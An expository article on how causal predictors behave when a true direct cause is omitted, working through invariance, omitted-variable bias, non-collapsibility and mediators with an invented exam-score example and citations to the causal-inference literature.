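# What happens when a causal predictor leaves out a true cause

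## Why direct causes are expected to predict well anywhere

A causal predictor is a statistical model that forecasts an outcome from its direct causes alone. Economists worked out the reasoning behind it in the 1940s. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers returned to it in the 2010s, hoping to fix a common failure. Models typically become less accurate outside the setting that supplied their training data, as Nastl and Hardt note in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024). An ordinary model uses any association in its training data, including accidents of the place or period. A cause, on this reasoning, produces its effect in the same way wherever it operates, so a model that uses only causes should stay more accurate in new settings.

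The reasoning is correct given its assumptions, and a short calculation shows why. But one assumption is that the model includes every direct cause of the outcome. In practice, someone has to choose the causes from the variables in the dataset, which may not include them all.

### Structural equations and interventions

Exam scores make a convenient illustration (the setting and its numbers are invented). Let Y be a student's score, X the hours of study and U the quality of the teaching, and suppose that

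Y = βX + γU + ε.

β is the change in the score when study rises by one unit and teaching stays the same, and γ is the change when teaching rises by one unit and study stays the same. ε is the effect of everything else on the score, and it has mean zero and is independent of X and U. We assume that X and U are standardised to mean zero and variance 1, and that β, γ and the variance of ε also equal 1. Good teachers may get their students to study more, so X and U can be correlated, and in the training data their correlation is 0.6.

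This is a structural equation, meaning that it describes how Y comes about as well as how Y varies with X and U. Rearranging it to put X on the left is valid algebra, but the result does not describe how X comes about. For example, bribing the examiner to raise Y does not make anyone study longer. The variables on the right, X and U, are the direct causes of Y, also called its parents.

An intervention changes how one variable is determined. Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, traces the modern treatment to a 1943 example by the Norwegian economist Haavelmo, in which a government adjusts its spending to hold national income at a chosen level. Haavelmo represented the policy by modifying the equation for income and leaving the others intact. Pearl regards that step as the basis of every current formalism of causal inference. In the exam example, a school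 that makes study hall compulsory replaces whatever process used to determine X but leaves the equation for Y unchanged.

An environment is a setting with its own distribution of the data, such as a particular school, state or year. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) focuses mostly on environments that differ because of interventions nobody planned or fully controlled. For example, one school may have longer hours and another better teachers, but the analyst sees only that their data differ.

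### Why the distribution given all the parents stays fixed

Among students with X = x and U = u, the score is βx + γu + ε, and only ε varies. Because ε is independent of X and U, these students' scores have the distribution of ε shifted by the constant βx + γu. This distribution doesn't depend on how the students came to have x and u, or on how common such students are. For example, compulsory study hall puts more students at x = 2, but it doesn't change the distribution of scores among students with x = 2 and u = 0.

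Invariance means that the distribution of the outcome given the chosen features is the same in every environment. Peters and colleagues prove that the direct causes of the outcome have this property in any linear system of structural equations without feedback loops, under interventions on any variables except the outcome itself. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, gives a version that doesn't assume linearity and calls the proof trivial.

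Haavelmo (1944) called the idea autonomy. In *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, he imagines someone who measures how far down a car's gas pedal is and how fast the car goes on a flat, dry road. The resulting curve may be very accurate, and it is enough for driving at a set speed, but it fails as soon as any working part of the car changes. The laws of friction and thermodynamics still hold for the parts they describe, whatever happens to the rest of the car. Haavelmo wanted economists to look for relations like these.

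Features that are not causes can behave like the pedal curve. Let Z = Y + η be the score that a student reports in a survey, where the reporting error η is independent of everything else and has variance 1. Define risk as the mean squared prediction error in one environment. In the training schools, the variance of Y is 1 + 1 + 2(0.6) + 1 = 4.2. The best linear predictor from Z alone is (4.2/5.2)Z, or about 0.81Z, and its risk is 4.2 × (1/5.2), about 0.81. A predictor that uses both causes with their correct coefficients has error ε, so its risk is 1, which is higher than the risk of predicting from Z, an effect of Y.

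Now suppose students in a new school misreport wildly, so that η has variance 9. The old rule, 0.81Z, has a risk of about 6, which is worse than the 4.2 from guessing the average score for everybody. The predictor that uses the two causes still has a risk of 1.

### The worst-case guarantee

Worst-case risk is the highest risk over a stated set of possible environments, and the statement of the set matters a great deal. Take any linear predictor bX + cU. Its error is (β − b)X + (γ − c)U + ε, and since ε is independent of the rest, its risk is

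E[((β − b)X + (γ − c)U)²] + Var(ε).

If b = β and c = γ, the first term vanishes and the risk is 1 in every environment. With any other choice, some intervention makes the first term arbitrarily large. Suppose b = 1.2 where β = 1, c is correct, and an intervention gives X a standard deviation of s. The risk is then 1 + 0.04s², which is only 1.04 when s = 1 but 5 when s = 10 and 401 when s = 100. Similarly, if interventions can spread Z arbitrarily widely, the risk of a predictor that puts any weight on Z can grow without limit. So if the set contains arbitrarily large interventions on every feature, the causal coefficients (with zero for every feature that is not a parent) are the only linear predictor with a finite worst-case risk.

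The usual citation for the general result is Theorem 1 of *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2015). For any set of features with the invariance property, such as the parents of Y, predicting from that set alone minimises the worst-case risk over all new environments that preserve the property.

In the training environment, least squares on all the features by construction predicts at least as well as the causal coefficients. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) points out that the difference can be large, and that real shifts are seldom arbitrarily large. A causal predictor can therefore be the best choice for the worst case but a poor one for the shifts that occur in practice.

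It also rests on three assumptions.

Completeness means that every parent of Y is among the features. Nastl and Hardt name this as a condition for applying the theorem to new domains, and Peters and colleagues warn that invariance need not hold when the analysis ignores some of the direct causes.

Stability: the equation for Y does not change. The coefficients are the same everywhere, and so is the distribution of ε. This can fail. Nastl and Hardt cite research in which smaller classes may have improved results in Tennessee but did so much less in California, and if that is right there is no single β to learn. (An unrecorded parent could produce the same pattern with the equation intact. If small classes help only where experienced teachers are available, and nobody recorded experience, the effect of class size will seem to vary by state. From outside, it can be hard to say which assumption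 has failed.)

Under feature-only shifts, whatever is different about the new environment affects Y only through the features. A school that starts marking more leniently violates this, because the change affects marks directly. Bühlmann lists stability and feature-only shifts as separate conditions, then combines them into one formal assumption.

No amount of training data can confirm that the assumptions hold in an unseen environment. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues acknowledge this, and they believe that no nontrivial claim about such environments is possible without some such assumption.

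The sections that follow drop completeness and keep the other two. That is enough to put the guarantee in doubt. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, show where the trouble enters. When the features include X but not U, the distribution of Y that an analyst can see in environment e is

P_e(Y | X) = ∫ P(Y | X, U) P_e(U | X) dU.

The first factor in the integral is the causal mechanism, which is the same in every environment. The second is the distribution of the missing cause among people with a given X, and it has a subscript e because it may differ between environments. The relation between X and Y can therefore change even though the mechanism stays the same.

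Haavelmo called such a relation confluent. It combines two or more basic relations and usually has less autonomy than any of them. In his example, consumption depends on a good's price and on income, each relative to the cost of living. If all three series have moved together in the past, an equation with different coefficients may fit the data better than the true one, but it fails at the first price change that breaks the pattern.

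### Three predictors to compare

With U missing, there are three predictors worth keeping apart.

| Predictor | Formula | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Full-parent | βX + γU | both causes |
| True-coefficient | βX | X, and the value of β from somewhere |
| Short | bX, with b fitted by least squares to the training data | X only |

The full-parent predictor has all the protection just described and is the standard for the other two. The true-coefficient predictor keeps part of it. Its error is γU + ε, so its risk is γ²Var(U) + Var(ε) = 2 in every environment that does not change U. Any other coefficient b has a risk of (β − b)²Var(X) + 2 in an environment where X is independent of U. So if the set of environments includes one like that, no linear predictor that uses X alone can have a worst-case risk below 2, and the true-coefficient predictor achieves exactly 2. This is a special case of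 a result in *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2021), which also shows that in linear models unbounded interventions on X make the causal coefficient the unique best choice. The paper's interventions never act on the hidden variable, and the protection does not extend to shifts in U.

Christiansen and colleagues note that with a single feature, Gaussian variables and a hidden common cause, the training data do not in general determine β. Regressing Y on X gives the short predictor, which is the best predictor for the training data but may have a coefficient quite different from β.

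People who speak of a "causal model" often overlook whether it includes all the direct causes. Someone picks a list of causes, by hand or by algorithm, and fits a model to them. If the list is complete, the model is a full-parent predictor. If any direct cause is missing, it is a short predictor, even though every feature in it is a real cause.

### How a cause goes missing

Sometimes a true cause is left out because nobody recorded it. Zuo and Wang mention patients' underlying physiological states, which laboratory measurements capture only indirectly, and the preferences and local conditions behind survey answers. The effect of leaving out a cause also depends on where it sits in the causal graph. Borriero, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables*, distinguish two cases. If the hidden variable is a mediator on the path from X to Y,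 dropping it makes X a parent of Y, and the relation stays invariant as long as nothing intervenes on the hidden variable. If it is a common cause of X and Y, the equation for Y can keep its form and its error distribution, but the error is no longer independent of X, which regression requires it to be.

A cautious expert may leave out a true cause even when it is in the data. In 16 prediction tasks, Nastl and Hardt found that models with every feature beat models with only causal ones. They labelled a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and the reverse is hard to argue, and they acknowledge that this risks excluding true direct causes. For diabetes, 4 of 25 features qualified: sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Obesity did not, because insulin treatment can itself lead to weight gain, though most doctors would include obesity in a list of the causes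 of diabetes. Diet and physical activity were also left out, since people change their habits after a diagnosis. Nastl and Hardt also built a more inclusive list of "arguably causal" features, which has 17 entries for diabetes, but a longer list lets in more variables that may be effects.

Causal discovery algorithms, which try to find the parents from the data, also tend to miss causes. Nastl and Hardt ran three of them. Invariant causal prediction, the method of Peters and colleagues, returned any parents in only 1 of 6 tasks, and two older algorithms, PC and FCI, did so in 4 of 14 and 1 of 14. Peters and colleagues designed their method so that, with high probability, everything it returns is a real parent, and an empty list satisfies this guarantee. When Bühlmann and others applied it to measurements of 6,170 yeast genes, it found eight significant cause-and-effect pairs, of which six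 proved to be strong real effects. That is useful for deciding which experiment to run next, but as a list of features for prediction it leaves out nearly everything. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues observe that the method selects no features when the training environments are all identical.

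## An omitted cause that is unrelated to the included features

A missing cause does the least harm when it is unrelated to the causes the predictor uses. Suppose the schools in the exam example assign teachers by lottery, so that the quality of teaching, U, is independent of hours of study, X. Their correlation is then 0 throughout this section, instead of 0.6. As before, Y = βX + γU + ε, with β, γ and all three variances equal to 1. In this case, leaving out U only adds noise.

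### What the short predictor learns

Least squares with one feature gives the slope Cov(X, Y)/Var(X). Substituting the equation for Y,

b = [β Var(X) + γ Cov(X, U) + Cov(X, ε)] / Var(X).

Both covariances are zero, so b = β. The intercept, γE[U], is also zero because U has mean zero. The short predictor is therefore identical to the true-coefficient predictor, and finding it does not require knowing β in advance.

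Its error is Y − βX = γU + ε. The two terms are independent, so their variances add, and the risk is

Var(ε) + γ² Var(U) = 1 + 1 = 2.

The full-parent predictor has a risk of 1, so leaving out U doubles the risk. Leaving out U also doubles the number of students needed to estimate β with a given precision, because the sampling variance of the slope is proportional to the error variance.

More data on study hours and scores would not remove the loss. Among students who study for x hours, scores still have a variance of 2, because these students had different teachers and x does not indicate which teacher each had. The best prediction for them is their average score, βx, and a more flexible model fitted to X alone cannot improve on it. Better predictions require measuring U or something related to it.

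The loss is also the same in every school if U has the same distribution in all of them and stays independent of X. A school with compulsory study hall may have a very different distribution of X, but the error is still γU + ε and the risk is still 2. So βX is the best predictor from X alone in every environment, and accuracy in training does not conflict with accuracy elsewhere.

An analyst who reports accuracy as the share of variance explained can easily miss that the risk stays the same. In training, Y has a variance of 3 and the short predictor explains a third of it. The same predictor explains 9/11, or 82%, of the variance in a school where X has a variance of 9, and 11% in a school where X has a variance of 0.25, although its risk is 2 in all three settings.

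Unlike ordinary measurement errors, the errors for students in the same class don't cancel out, because the students share a teacher and therefore share U. If the errors were independent, the prediction error for the average score of a class of 30 would have a variance of 2/30, or about 0.07. With a shared U, the variance is 1 + 1/30, or about 1.03. Omitting U doesn't bias the slope, but anyone who uses the predictor to compare classes will be far too confident if they treat the errors as independent.

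### Why invariance survives

In the mixture formula from the previous section, the only factor that can differ between environments is P_e(U | X), the distribution of the missing cause given X. If U is independent of X in every environment, this factor equals P_e(U). If P_e(U) is also the same in every environment, so is the distribution of Y given X. The argument doesn't assume that the equation for Y is linear.

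Peters and colleagues prove the linear version with explicit conditions on the interventions, and they extend it to nonlinear equations. Interventions may act on the recorded features, but not on Y, the hidden causes, or anything upstream of the hidden causes. The upstream condition is easy to overlook. For example, a school that raises salaries and so attracts better teachers changes the distribution of U, even if it has no policy on teaching. The hidden causes also must not be connected to the recorded ones in a way that makes them correlated, such as through a common cause.

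Borriero and colleagues extend the result to several outcomes at once. A hidden variable that affects two outcomes but none of the features leaves each outcome's relation to the features invariant, though it makes the two outcomes' errors correlated. They simulated eight recorded variables, three hidden ones (two of them mediators) and two outcomes. A procedure that looks for invariant relations found the correct observed parents in 92% of 50 runs. Hidden causes of this kind therefore need not prevent the search from finding the correct parents, although the simulation was designed to satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

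### When the average or the spread of U changes

A lottery within each school keeps U unrelated to X, but it doesn't make teachers equally good in every school. Suppose that the average of U is 0 in training and m in a new school. Every prediction is then wrong by γm in the same direction, and the risk is

Var(ε) + γ²(Var(U) + m²) = 2 + m².

That is 3 when m = 1, 6 when m = 2 and 11 when m = 3. If the average of U can change by arbitrarily large amounts across environments, no predictor that uses X alone has a finite worst-case risk.

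The slope is still right, however, so a school can use the predictor to find the 20 students most likely to do badly, because the intercept doesn't affect which students it picks. But if the school uses it to predict how many students will fall below the pass mark, it will get the wrong number. The predictor also keeps its advantage over guessing the training average for everybody, which has a risk of 3 + m².

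Zuo and Wang simulated this kind of shift. Their outcome is the sum of a recorded cause, an independent unrecorded cause and noise, each with variance 1. They moved the average of the unrecorded cause by up to 4, and the predictor that used only the recorded cause became less accurate as the average moved. By the formula above, a predictor trained entirely at an average of zero would have a risk of 18 when the average is 4. Adding a proxy for the missing cause reduced the error, but the shift still affected the predictor.

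If the analyst pools data from several schools, differences between schools in the average of U can also bias the slope. Suppose that X and U both average 0 in one school and 1 in another, and that within each school they are independent with variance 1. With equal numbers from each school, the pooled data have a covariance of 0.25 between X and U and a variance of 1.25 for X. The pooled slope is 1 + 0.25/1.25 = 1.2, while the slope within each school is 1. Independence within every environment is therefore not enough to justify a pooled regression. Giving each school its own intercept restores the slope of 1.

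If the variance of U rises from 1 to 4 and its average stays at 0, the slope and intercept are still right and βX is still the best prediction from X, but the risk rises from 2 to 5. Uncertainty estimates from the training schools are also wrong in the new school. With Gaussian variables, a 95% prediction interval from the training schools extends about 2.8 points either side of the prediction, but it contains only 78% of the new school's scores.

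Invariance requires the whole distribution of Y given X to stay the same across environments, so a change in spread breaks it even when the coefficient is correct. In an example from Peters and colleagues, a variable has similar regression coefficients in two environments, but their method rejects it because the residual variance differs. The same test could reject hours of study in the exam example, even though it is a real cause and its effect is estimated correctly.

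Newer methods still need a stable U. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) allows hidden variables to be correlated with the features, but it makes the strong assumption that these unmeasured variables have the same distribution in every environment. It also assumes that interventions change only the noise levels of the recorded features.

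### When the omitted cause changes the effect of X

So far an hour of study has been worth the same with a good teacher as with a bad one. If it isn't, the equation needs an interaction term:

Y = βX + γU + κXU + ε.

An extra hour now adds β + κU points, which depends on the teacher. With U independent of X, the average score among students with X = x is

γE[U] + (β + κE[U])x,

so the short predictor has slope β + κE[U]. This is the correct average effect of study in the training schools, but it need not be the average effect anywhere else. If κ = 0.5 and U averages 0 in training, the slope is 1. In a school where U averages 1, the best slope is 1.5, and where it averages −2 the best slope is 0. A change in the average of U, which previously affected only the intercept, now affects the slope too. With κ = 0.5 the short predictor has a risk of 2.25 in training and 3.5 in the school where U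 averages 1.

An interaction could make the effect of small classes differ between Tennessee and California, as it may in the earlier example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small class adds 5 points if the teacher is experienced and nothing otherwise. The average effect is then 4 points in a state where 80% of teachers are experienced and 1 point in a state where 20% are. An analyst with no record of experience would conclude that class size works differently in the two states, even though the equation that includes experience is the same in both.

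Interactions also mean that invariance no longer guarantees constant risk, as it did in the additive case. Suppose U is independent of X and its distribution stays fixed, with mean 0 and variance 1. By the mixture formula, the distribution of Y given X is invariant, but the variance of Y among students with X = x is (1 + 0.5x)² + 1, which depends on x. If X has mean 0 and standard deviation s, the risk of the short predictor is 2 + 0.25s², which is 2.25 when s = 1 and 27 when s = 10. The short predictor is still the best one available from X alone, but its worst-case risk is unbounded if interventions can make s arbitrarily large.

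### Logistic regression and non-collapsibility

Epidemiologists call the interaction case "effect modification." An estimated association can change when an analyst adjusts for another variable, and *Rothman diagrams* (2023) attributes this change to a combination of confounding, effect modification and non-collapsibility. Confounding requires U to be related to X, but non-collapsibility can occur even when U is unrelated to X and the equation has no interaction term.

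It matters most when the outcome is yes or no. Logistic regression, the usual model for such outcomes, makes the log-odds a linear function of the causes. If p is the probability of a yes, the log-odds are log(p/(1 − p)), also written logit(p). Let Y = 1 if a student passes, X = 1 if the student attends study hall and 0 otherwise, and U = +1 for good teaching and −1 for poor teaching, each equally likely and unrelated to X. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that

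logit P(Y = 1) = X + 2U.

Study hall raises the probability of passing from 0.88 to 0.95 with good teaching and from 0.12 to 0.27 with poor teaching. In both groups the log-odds rise by exactly 1. Half the students have each kind of teaching, so the overall probability of passing is 0.50 without study hall and 0.61 with it. The corresponding log-odds are 0 and 0.45, so a logistic regression on study hall (X) that leaves out teaching quality (U) gives a coefficient of 0.45 instead of 1.

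This happens because the logistic curve is steepest at a probability of 0.5 and nearly flat close to 0 and 1. A coefficient of 1 would raise a student's probability of passing by 0.23 if it started at 0.5, but without study hall every student here is at either 0.88 or 0.12. The coefficient raises those probabilities by 0.07 and 0.15, for an average of 0.11. A single curve that starts at 0.5 gives the same average gain when its coefficient is 0.45.

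A measure of association is collapsible if leaving out a variable that is independent of X does not change it. Neither the coefficient of a logistic regression nor the odds ratio, which is e raised to that coefficient, is collapsible. Daniel, Zhang and Farewell (2020), in *Making apples from oranges*, stress that both change whenever the omitted variable is associated with the outcome, whatever the sample size and even in an ideal randomised trial. In their example, treatment multiplies every patient's odds by 10, but the odds ratio is only about 1.6 when the analyst leaves out a strong cause that is independent of treatment.

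*A Geometric Approach to Assess Bias Due to Omitted Covariates* derives the direction of the change from the shape of the link function, which connects the average outcome to the linear equation (here, the logit). Daniel and colleagues build on this idea by looking at the function that converts a person's probability without treatment into their probability with it. When the odds ratio is constant, this function is curved, so averaging its outputs is not the same as applying it to the average input. When the difference or the ratio of the probabilities is constant, the function is a straight line, so those two measures are collapsible.

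The shrinkage is greater when U affects the outcome more strongly. If the coefficient of U in the example is 0.5 instead of 2, the short model's coefficient for study hall is 0.94. The study hall coefficient is 0.80 if U's coefficient is 1, and 0.08 if U's coefficient is 4. *Conditional average treatment effect estimation with marginally constrained models* (2022) works through a similar case, in which the log odds ratio moves towards zero as the omitted variable creates larger differences in the untreated risks.

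*A Geometric Approach* calls the change in the coefficient a bias. Daniel and colleagues treat the two coefficients as different quantities, one for people who share a value of the omitted variable and one for the population as a whole. For prediction from X alone, the smaller coefficient is correct. A predictor that used the true coefficient of 1 would forecast a 73% pass rate for students who attend study hall, but only 61% of them pass. In the linear model, this predictor was the same as the short predictor, but here it is worse, even in the training data.

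Omitting U does not break invariance in this example, as long as its distribution is fixed. The pass rates are 0.50 and 0.61 in every school, however many students attend study hall. If the share of students with good teaching changes, both the rates and the coefficient change:

| Share with good teaching | Pass rate, no study hall | Pass rate, study hall | Coefficient of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
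| 80% | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| 100% | 0.88 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

At 80%, most of the error comes from the intercept, since the old model still predicts 0.50 and 0.61. The coefficient changes slightly, even though study hall raises each student's log-odds by 1 in every row.

*Rothman diagrams* gives an example in which the odds ratio is 1.537 in each of two age groups but as low as 1.229 when the groups are combined. This minimum occurs when about 48% of the population is aged 18 to 64 and the rest are older. *On estimands in sequential target trial emulation* (2026) describes how the same thing can happen over time within a single study that uses observational records to imitate a series of randomised trials. If certain kinds of patient drop out, the mix of remaining patients changes, and the coefficient of a logistic regression that ignores patient characteristics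 drifts even though the causal effect is constant. Odds ratios and hazard ratios both behave this way, and 30 of the 38 such studies in a review the paper cites reported one or the other.

Omitting a cause creates a further problem when a feature takes many values. Let X be hours of study again, with the same equation. The probability of passing given X alone is the average of two logistic curves, which is not a logistic curve. Its log-odds rise by 0.45 between X = 0 and X = 1, by 0.60 over the next unit, and by 0.78 and 0.90 over the two after that. A logistic regression fitted to students between 0 and 1 would predict a pass rate of 0.86 at X = 4, where the true rate is 0.94. The relation between X and Y is invariant, but the model has the wrong shape for it, and the error appears only when X moves beyond the fitted range. Kook, Saengkyongam and colleagues (2023) note in *Model-based causal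 feature selection for general response types* that many common regression models lose their form in this way when an analyst leaves out a variable associated with the outcome.

Models of the time until an event have a related problem. The hazard is the rate at which the event happens among people who have not yet had it, and the hazard ratio compares that rate between two groups. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that half of all patients are frail, with a hazard of 1 per year, half are robust, with a hazard of 0.1, and an exposure doubles everyone's hazard. If frailty is unrecorded and unrelated to exposure at the start, the hazard ratio is 2 at first, but about 1.26 after one year and 1.09 after two. Frail patients who are exposed have the event soonest, so the exposed patients who remain are more likely to be robust than the unexposed patients who remain. Frailty and exposure are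 therefore no longer independent among those who remain. *Built-in Selection Bias in Proportional Hazards Models with Omitted Covariates* (2026) identifies this selection as the reason that the hazard ratio is not collapsible.

### The exact condition

In the linear model without an interaction, the short predictor's error is γU + ε. It is pure noise if its distribution is the same at every value of X and in every environment. Since ε already has this property, the requirement falls on U:

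P_e(U | X = x) is the same distribution for every x and every e.

"For every x" means that U is independent of X, and "for every e" means that the distribution of U does not shift. If this condition holds, leaving out U only adds noise. The slope is still β, and the risk is Var(ε) + γ²Var(U) in every environment. When ε is Gaussian, the condition is also necessary, because adding the same independent Gaussian noise to two different distributions never makes them equal.

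If an analyst needs only the right slope and intercept, it is enough for the average of U given X = x to be the same for every x and every e. The spread of U may still change, but this affects only the size of the errors.

If the equation has an interaction or a logit, the full condition still guarantees that the distribution of Y given X is invariant, but not that the risk is constant or that the coefficient equals the causal one.

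Randomising X makes it independent of U within the experiment, but that independence does not carry over to settings where people choose X for themselves.

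## An omitted cause that is correlated with the included features

Most schools don't assign teachers by lottery, so hours of study (X) and quality of teaching (U) can be correlated. A student's hours then help predict the quality of the teaching that student received. The short predictor uses this information, which makes it more accurate in training but also makes it depend on a relation between X and U that may differ elsewhere.

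### The omitted-variable formula

Suppose that in environment e, the average of U among students with a given X is a straight line:

E_e[U | X] = μ_e + δ_e X.

Here δ_e is the difference in average teaching quality between students whose hours are one unit apart. Averaging Y = βX + γU + ε over students with the same X removes ε and leaves

E_e[Y | X] = γμ_e + (β + γδ_e)X.

The coefficient of X is therefore β + γδ_e. The term γδ_e is the omitted-variable bias, the part of U's effect that the short predictor wrongly includes in the coefficient of X. In the training schools, both variances are 1 and the correlation is 0.6, so δ = 0.6 and the short predictor is 1.6X, although β = 1.

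The bias lowers the training risk. The short predictor has a risk of 1.64 and the true-coefficient predictor has a risk of 2, because a student with high hours probably also has a good teacher, and 1.6X accounts for that. This advantage holds in every environment if μ, δ and the spread of U around the line are the same everywhere. The previous section required U to have the same distribution for every x and every e. Invariance requires only that, for each x, the distribution be the same for every e. The slope equaled β because the distribution was also the same for every x. But if γ isn't zero and either δ or μ differs between environments, the relation between X and Y differs too. For example, δ = 0 in a school that assigns teachers by lottery. There, the short predictor forecasts 3.2 for a student with X = 2, but such students score 2 on average.

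According to the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), the statistician David Cox credited the formula to Cochran's *The omission or addition of an independent variate in multiple linear regression* (1938), and Cochran credited it to Fisher's work of 1925. (An "independent variate" is an explanatory variable.) *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that Fisher had a special case, and that econometricians call the result the omitted variable bias formula.

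Cochran's version holds exactly in any dataset, with no assumption about how the data arose. Fit Y on both X and U by least squares, with coefficients b and g and residual r. Then fit U on X, with coefficient d and residual s. Substituting the second fit into the first gives

Y = (b + gd)X + (gs + r).

Least squares makes r and s uncorrelated with X, so gs + r is also uncorrelated with X. That property defines a least-squares fit, so b + gd must be the coefficient from fitting Y on X alone. *Long Story Short* (2021) extends the analysis beyond linear regression to models in which the other recorded features can have effects of any shape.

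With several features, the bias in each coefficient is γ times that feature's coefficient in a regression of U on all of them. The bias can therefore affect even features that are uncorrelated with U. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the analyst also records attendance, which has a correlation of 0.5 with hours of study and none with teaching quality. Regressing U on the two features gives coefficients of 0.8 for hours and −0.4 for attendance. Among students who study equally long, those who attend more are more likely to be studying out of general diligence, and so less likely to be studying because they have a good teacher. The short predictor's coefficient for attendance is therefore 0.4 too low.

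The bias can also reverse the sign of an effect. If students with poor teachers study more to compensate (δ = −0.6) and teaching matters twice as much as studying (γ = 2), the slope is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, and studying would seem to lower scores.

Whether to call this a bias depends on the purpose of the regression. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives the example of a regression of women's weight on their height that omits their parents' height and weight. The regression isn't missing anything as a description of the population sampled. The omission matters only if the slope is meant to be the effect of height in an equation that determines weight. If the omitted variable is a common cause of height and weight, the extra term is a spurious association. If it lies on the causal path between them, the extra term is part of the effect of height, and controlling for the variable would remove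 it. The formula is the same in both cases because it contains only correlations. An analyst has to know what causes what to work out which changes of environment will break the short predictor.

### When the omitted cause also affects X

Suppose that good teachers get their students to study more:

X = U + η,

where η covers every other influence on study time, such as jobs and family, and is independent of U. U has variance 1, as before, and so does η at first. The variance of X is then 1 + Var(η) and its covariance with U is 1, so the slope of the short predictor is

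1 + 1/(1 + Var(η)).

The best slope is 1.5 when η has variance 1. It is 1.2 in a school where students' circumstances vary more and η has variance 4. The teaching and the equation for scores are the same in both schools, but hours of study are a weaker sign of good teaching in the second. If the variables are Gaussian, students with X = 2 have an average U of 1 in the first school and 0.4 in the second.

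Varying η alone can move the slope to any value between 1 and 2. This is a problem for the causal approach, whose main expected benefit is that changes in the distribution of a cause do not harm its predictions.

A change in the average of η also causes errors. If a school persuades every student to study two units longer, the short predictor, 1.5X, forecasts a gain of 3 points, but scores rise by only 2. The forecast is too high because the slope of 1.5 partly reflects the better teaching that students who study longer tend to get, and the campaign does not improve the teaching. The best slope also depends on the variance of U. If that variance rises from 1 to 4 while η keeps a variance of 1, the best slope becomes 1 + 4/5 = 1.8.

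*Identifying Invariant Factors Across Multiple Environments with KL Regression* (2020) gives the same result for any number of features. In each environment, the least-squares coefficients are the causal coefficients plus a fixed vector multiplied by the inverse of that environment's feature covariance matrix. In the example, the fixed vector is the number 1 and the matrix is the variance of X, which is 2 in the first school and 5 in the second, so the bias is 0.5 in the first school and 0.2 in the second. With many correlated features, a change in the variance of one can change the coefficients of all the others.

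Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, compare different positions for a hidden variable whose distribution shifts. If it affects only X, then P(Y | X) is invariant, so an analyst can safely leave it out. If it affects both X and Y, then P(X), P(Y), P(Y | X) and P(X | Y) can all shift at once. The joint distribution of X and Y given the hidden variable stays the same, but an analyst can't condition on a variable that isn't in the data.

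Another simulation includes a hidden common cause of X and Y whose average differs between environments. Y rises with X within each environment, but a linear regression fitted to all the environments together has a negative slope, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. Three training methods designed to generalise to new environments behaved similarly.

The formula shows how this can happen. Let U now be course difficulty, which makes students study more and lowers their scores, with γ = −1.5 (again an invented number). With X = U + η and both variances 1, the slope within each school is 1 − 1.5/2 = 0.25. Now pool two schools of equal size where U averages −2 and 2. The variance of U in the pooled data is 5, and the slope is 1 − 1.5 × 5/6 = −0.25. Giving each school its own intercept brings the slope back to 0.25, which is still below the true β of 1. Separate intercepts removed all of the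 bias when U was independent of X within each school, but here they remove only the part that comes from differences between schools.

### When the omitted cause lies between X and Y

Now suppose that teachers give more of their time to students who work hard. Teaching quality is then a mediator:

U = X + η,

with η independent of X. Substituting this into the equation for scores gives Y = 2X + η + ε. The slope is 2 whatever the distribution of X, because η + ε is independent of X and no change to X affects it. The risk of 2X is also constant, at Var(η) + Var(ε) = 2.

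Here the short predictor is the right one to use. The true-coefficient predictor, βX, has an error of X + η + ε, so its risk is 2 + Var(X), which is 3 when X has variance 1 and 11 when X has variance 9. Its coefficient is correct for an extra hour of study with teaching held fixed, but in these schools an extra hour also brings better teaching. βX does better under large shifts in X only if those shifts don't change U, which is impossible if X causes U.

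The short predictor fails when how U depends on X changes. If teachers in a new school respond half as strongly, so that U = 0.5X + η, the best slope is 1.5. If a lottery assigns teachers, the best slope is 1. A change in the average of η moves the intercept, as a change in the omitted cause's average did when that cause was unrelated to X.

If U depends on X nonlinearly, for example U = X² + η, the distribution of Y given X is still invariant, but the best-fitting straight line can change between schools. With Gaussian X, the least-squares slope is 1 in a school where X averages 0 and 3 in a school where X averages 1. An analyst who knows that the omitted cause is a mediator therefore still needs a model flexible enough to fit the curve and training data that cover the range of X in the new school.

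Training data aren't always enough to distinguish a common cause from a mediator. In the standard case, where the variances are 1 and the correlation is 0.6, U could be a common cause, with X = 0.6U + η, or a mediator, with U = 0.6X + η, where η has variance 0.64 in both. If everything is Gaussian, X, U and Y have the same joint distribution either way, so even an analyst who had recorded U couldn't tell which it was from one environment. The short predictor is 1.6X with a risk of 1.64 in both cases.

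Now let other influences on study time raise the variance of X from 1 to 4. If U is a mediator, the risk of the short predictor is still 1.64. If U is a common cause, the best slope falls to 1.15 and the risk rises to 2.72, which is worse than the 2 that βX would have achieved. (The error can grow much larger than this, as the next section works out.)

### When a cause of the omitted cause is in the data

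In a third arrangement, the analyst has recorded something that affects U. Let W be a school's funding, which pays for better teachers and for a library where students can study:

U = W + ν and X = W + η,

where W, ν and η are independent with variance 1. W isn't a parent of Y, since funding affects scores only through teaching and study. A list restricted to direct causes would leave it out.

Without W, the data look much as they do with a hidden common cause. The variance of X is 2 and its covariance with U is 1, so the slope is 1.5, and it falls to 1.2 when Var(η) rises from 1 to 4. With W included, substituting for U gives

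Y = X + W + (ν + ε).

The last term is independent of both X and W, so the best coefficients are 1 and 1. They stay the same if funding, the distribution of X, or the effect of libraries on study time changes. Including W also lowers the training risk from 2.5 to 2. So adding a variable that is not a direct cause of the outcome can restore the invariance lost by omitting a direct cause.

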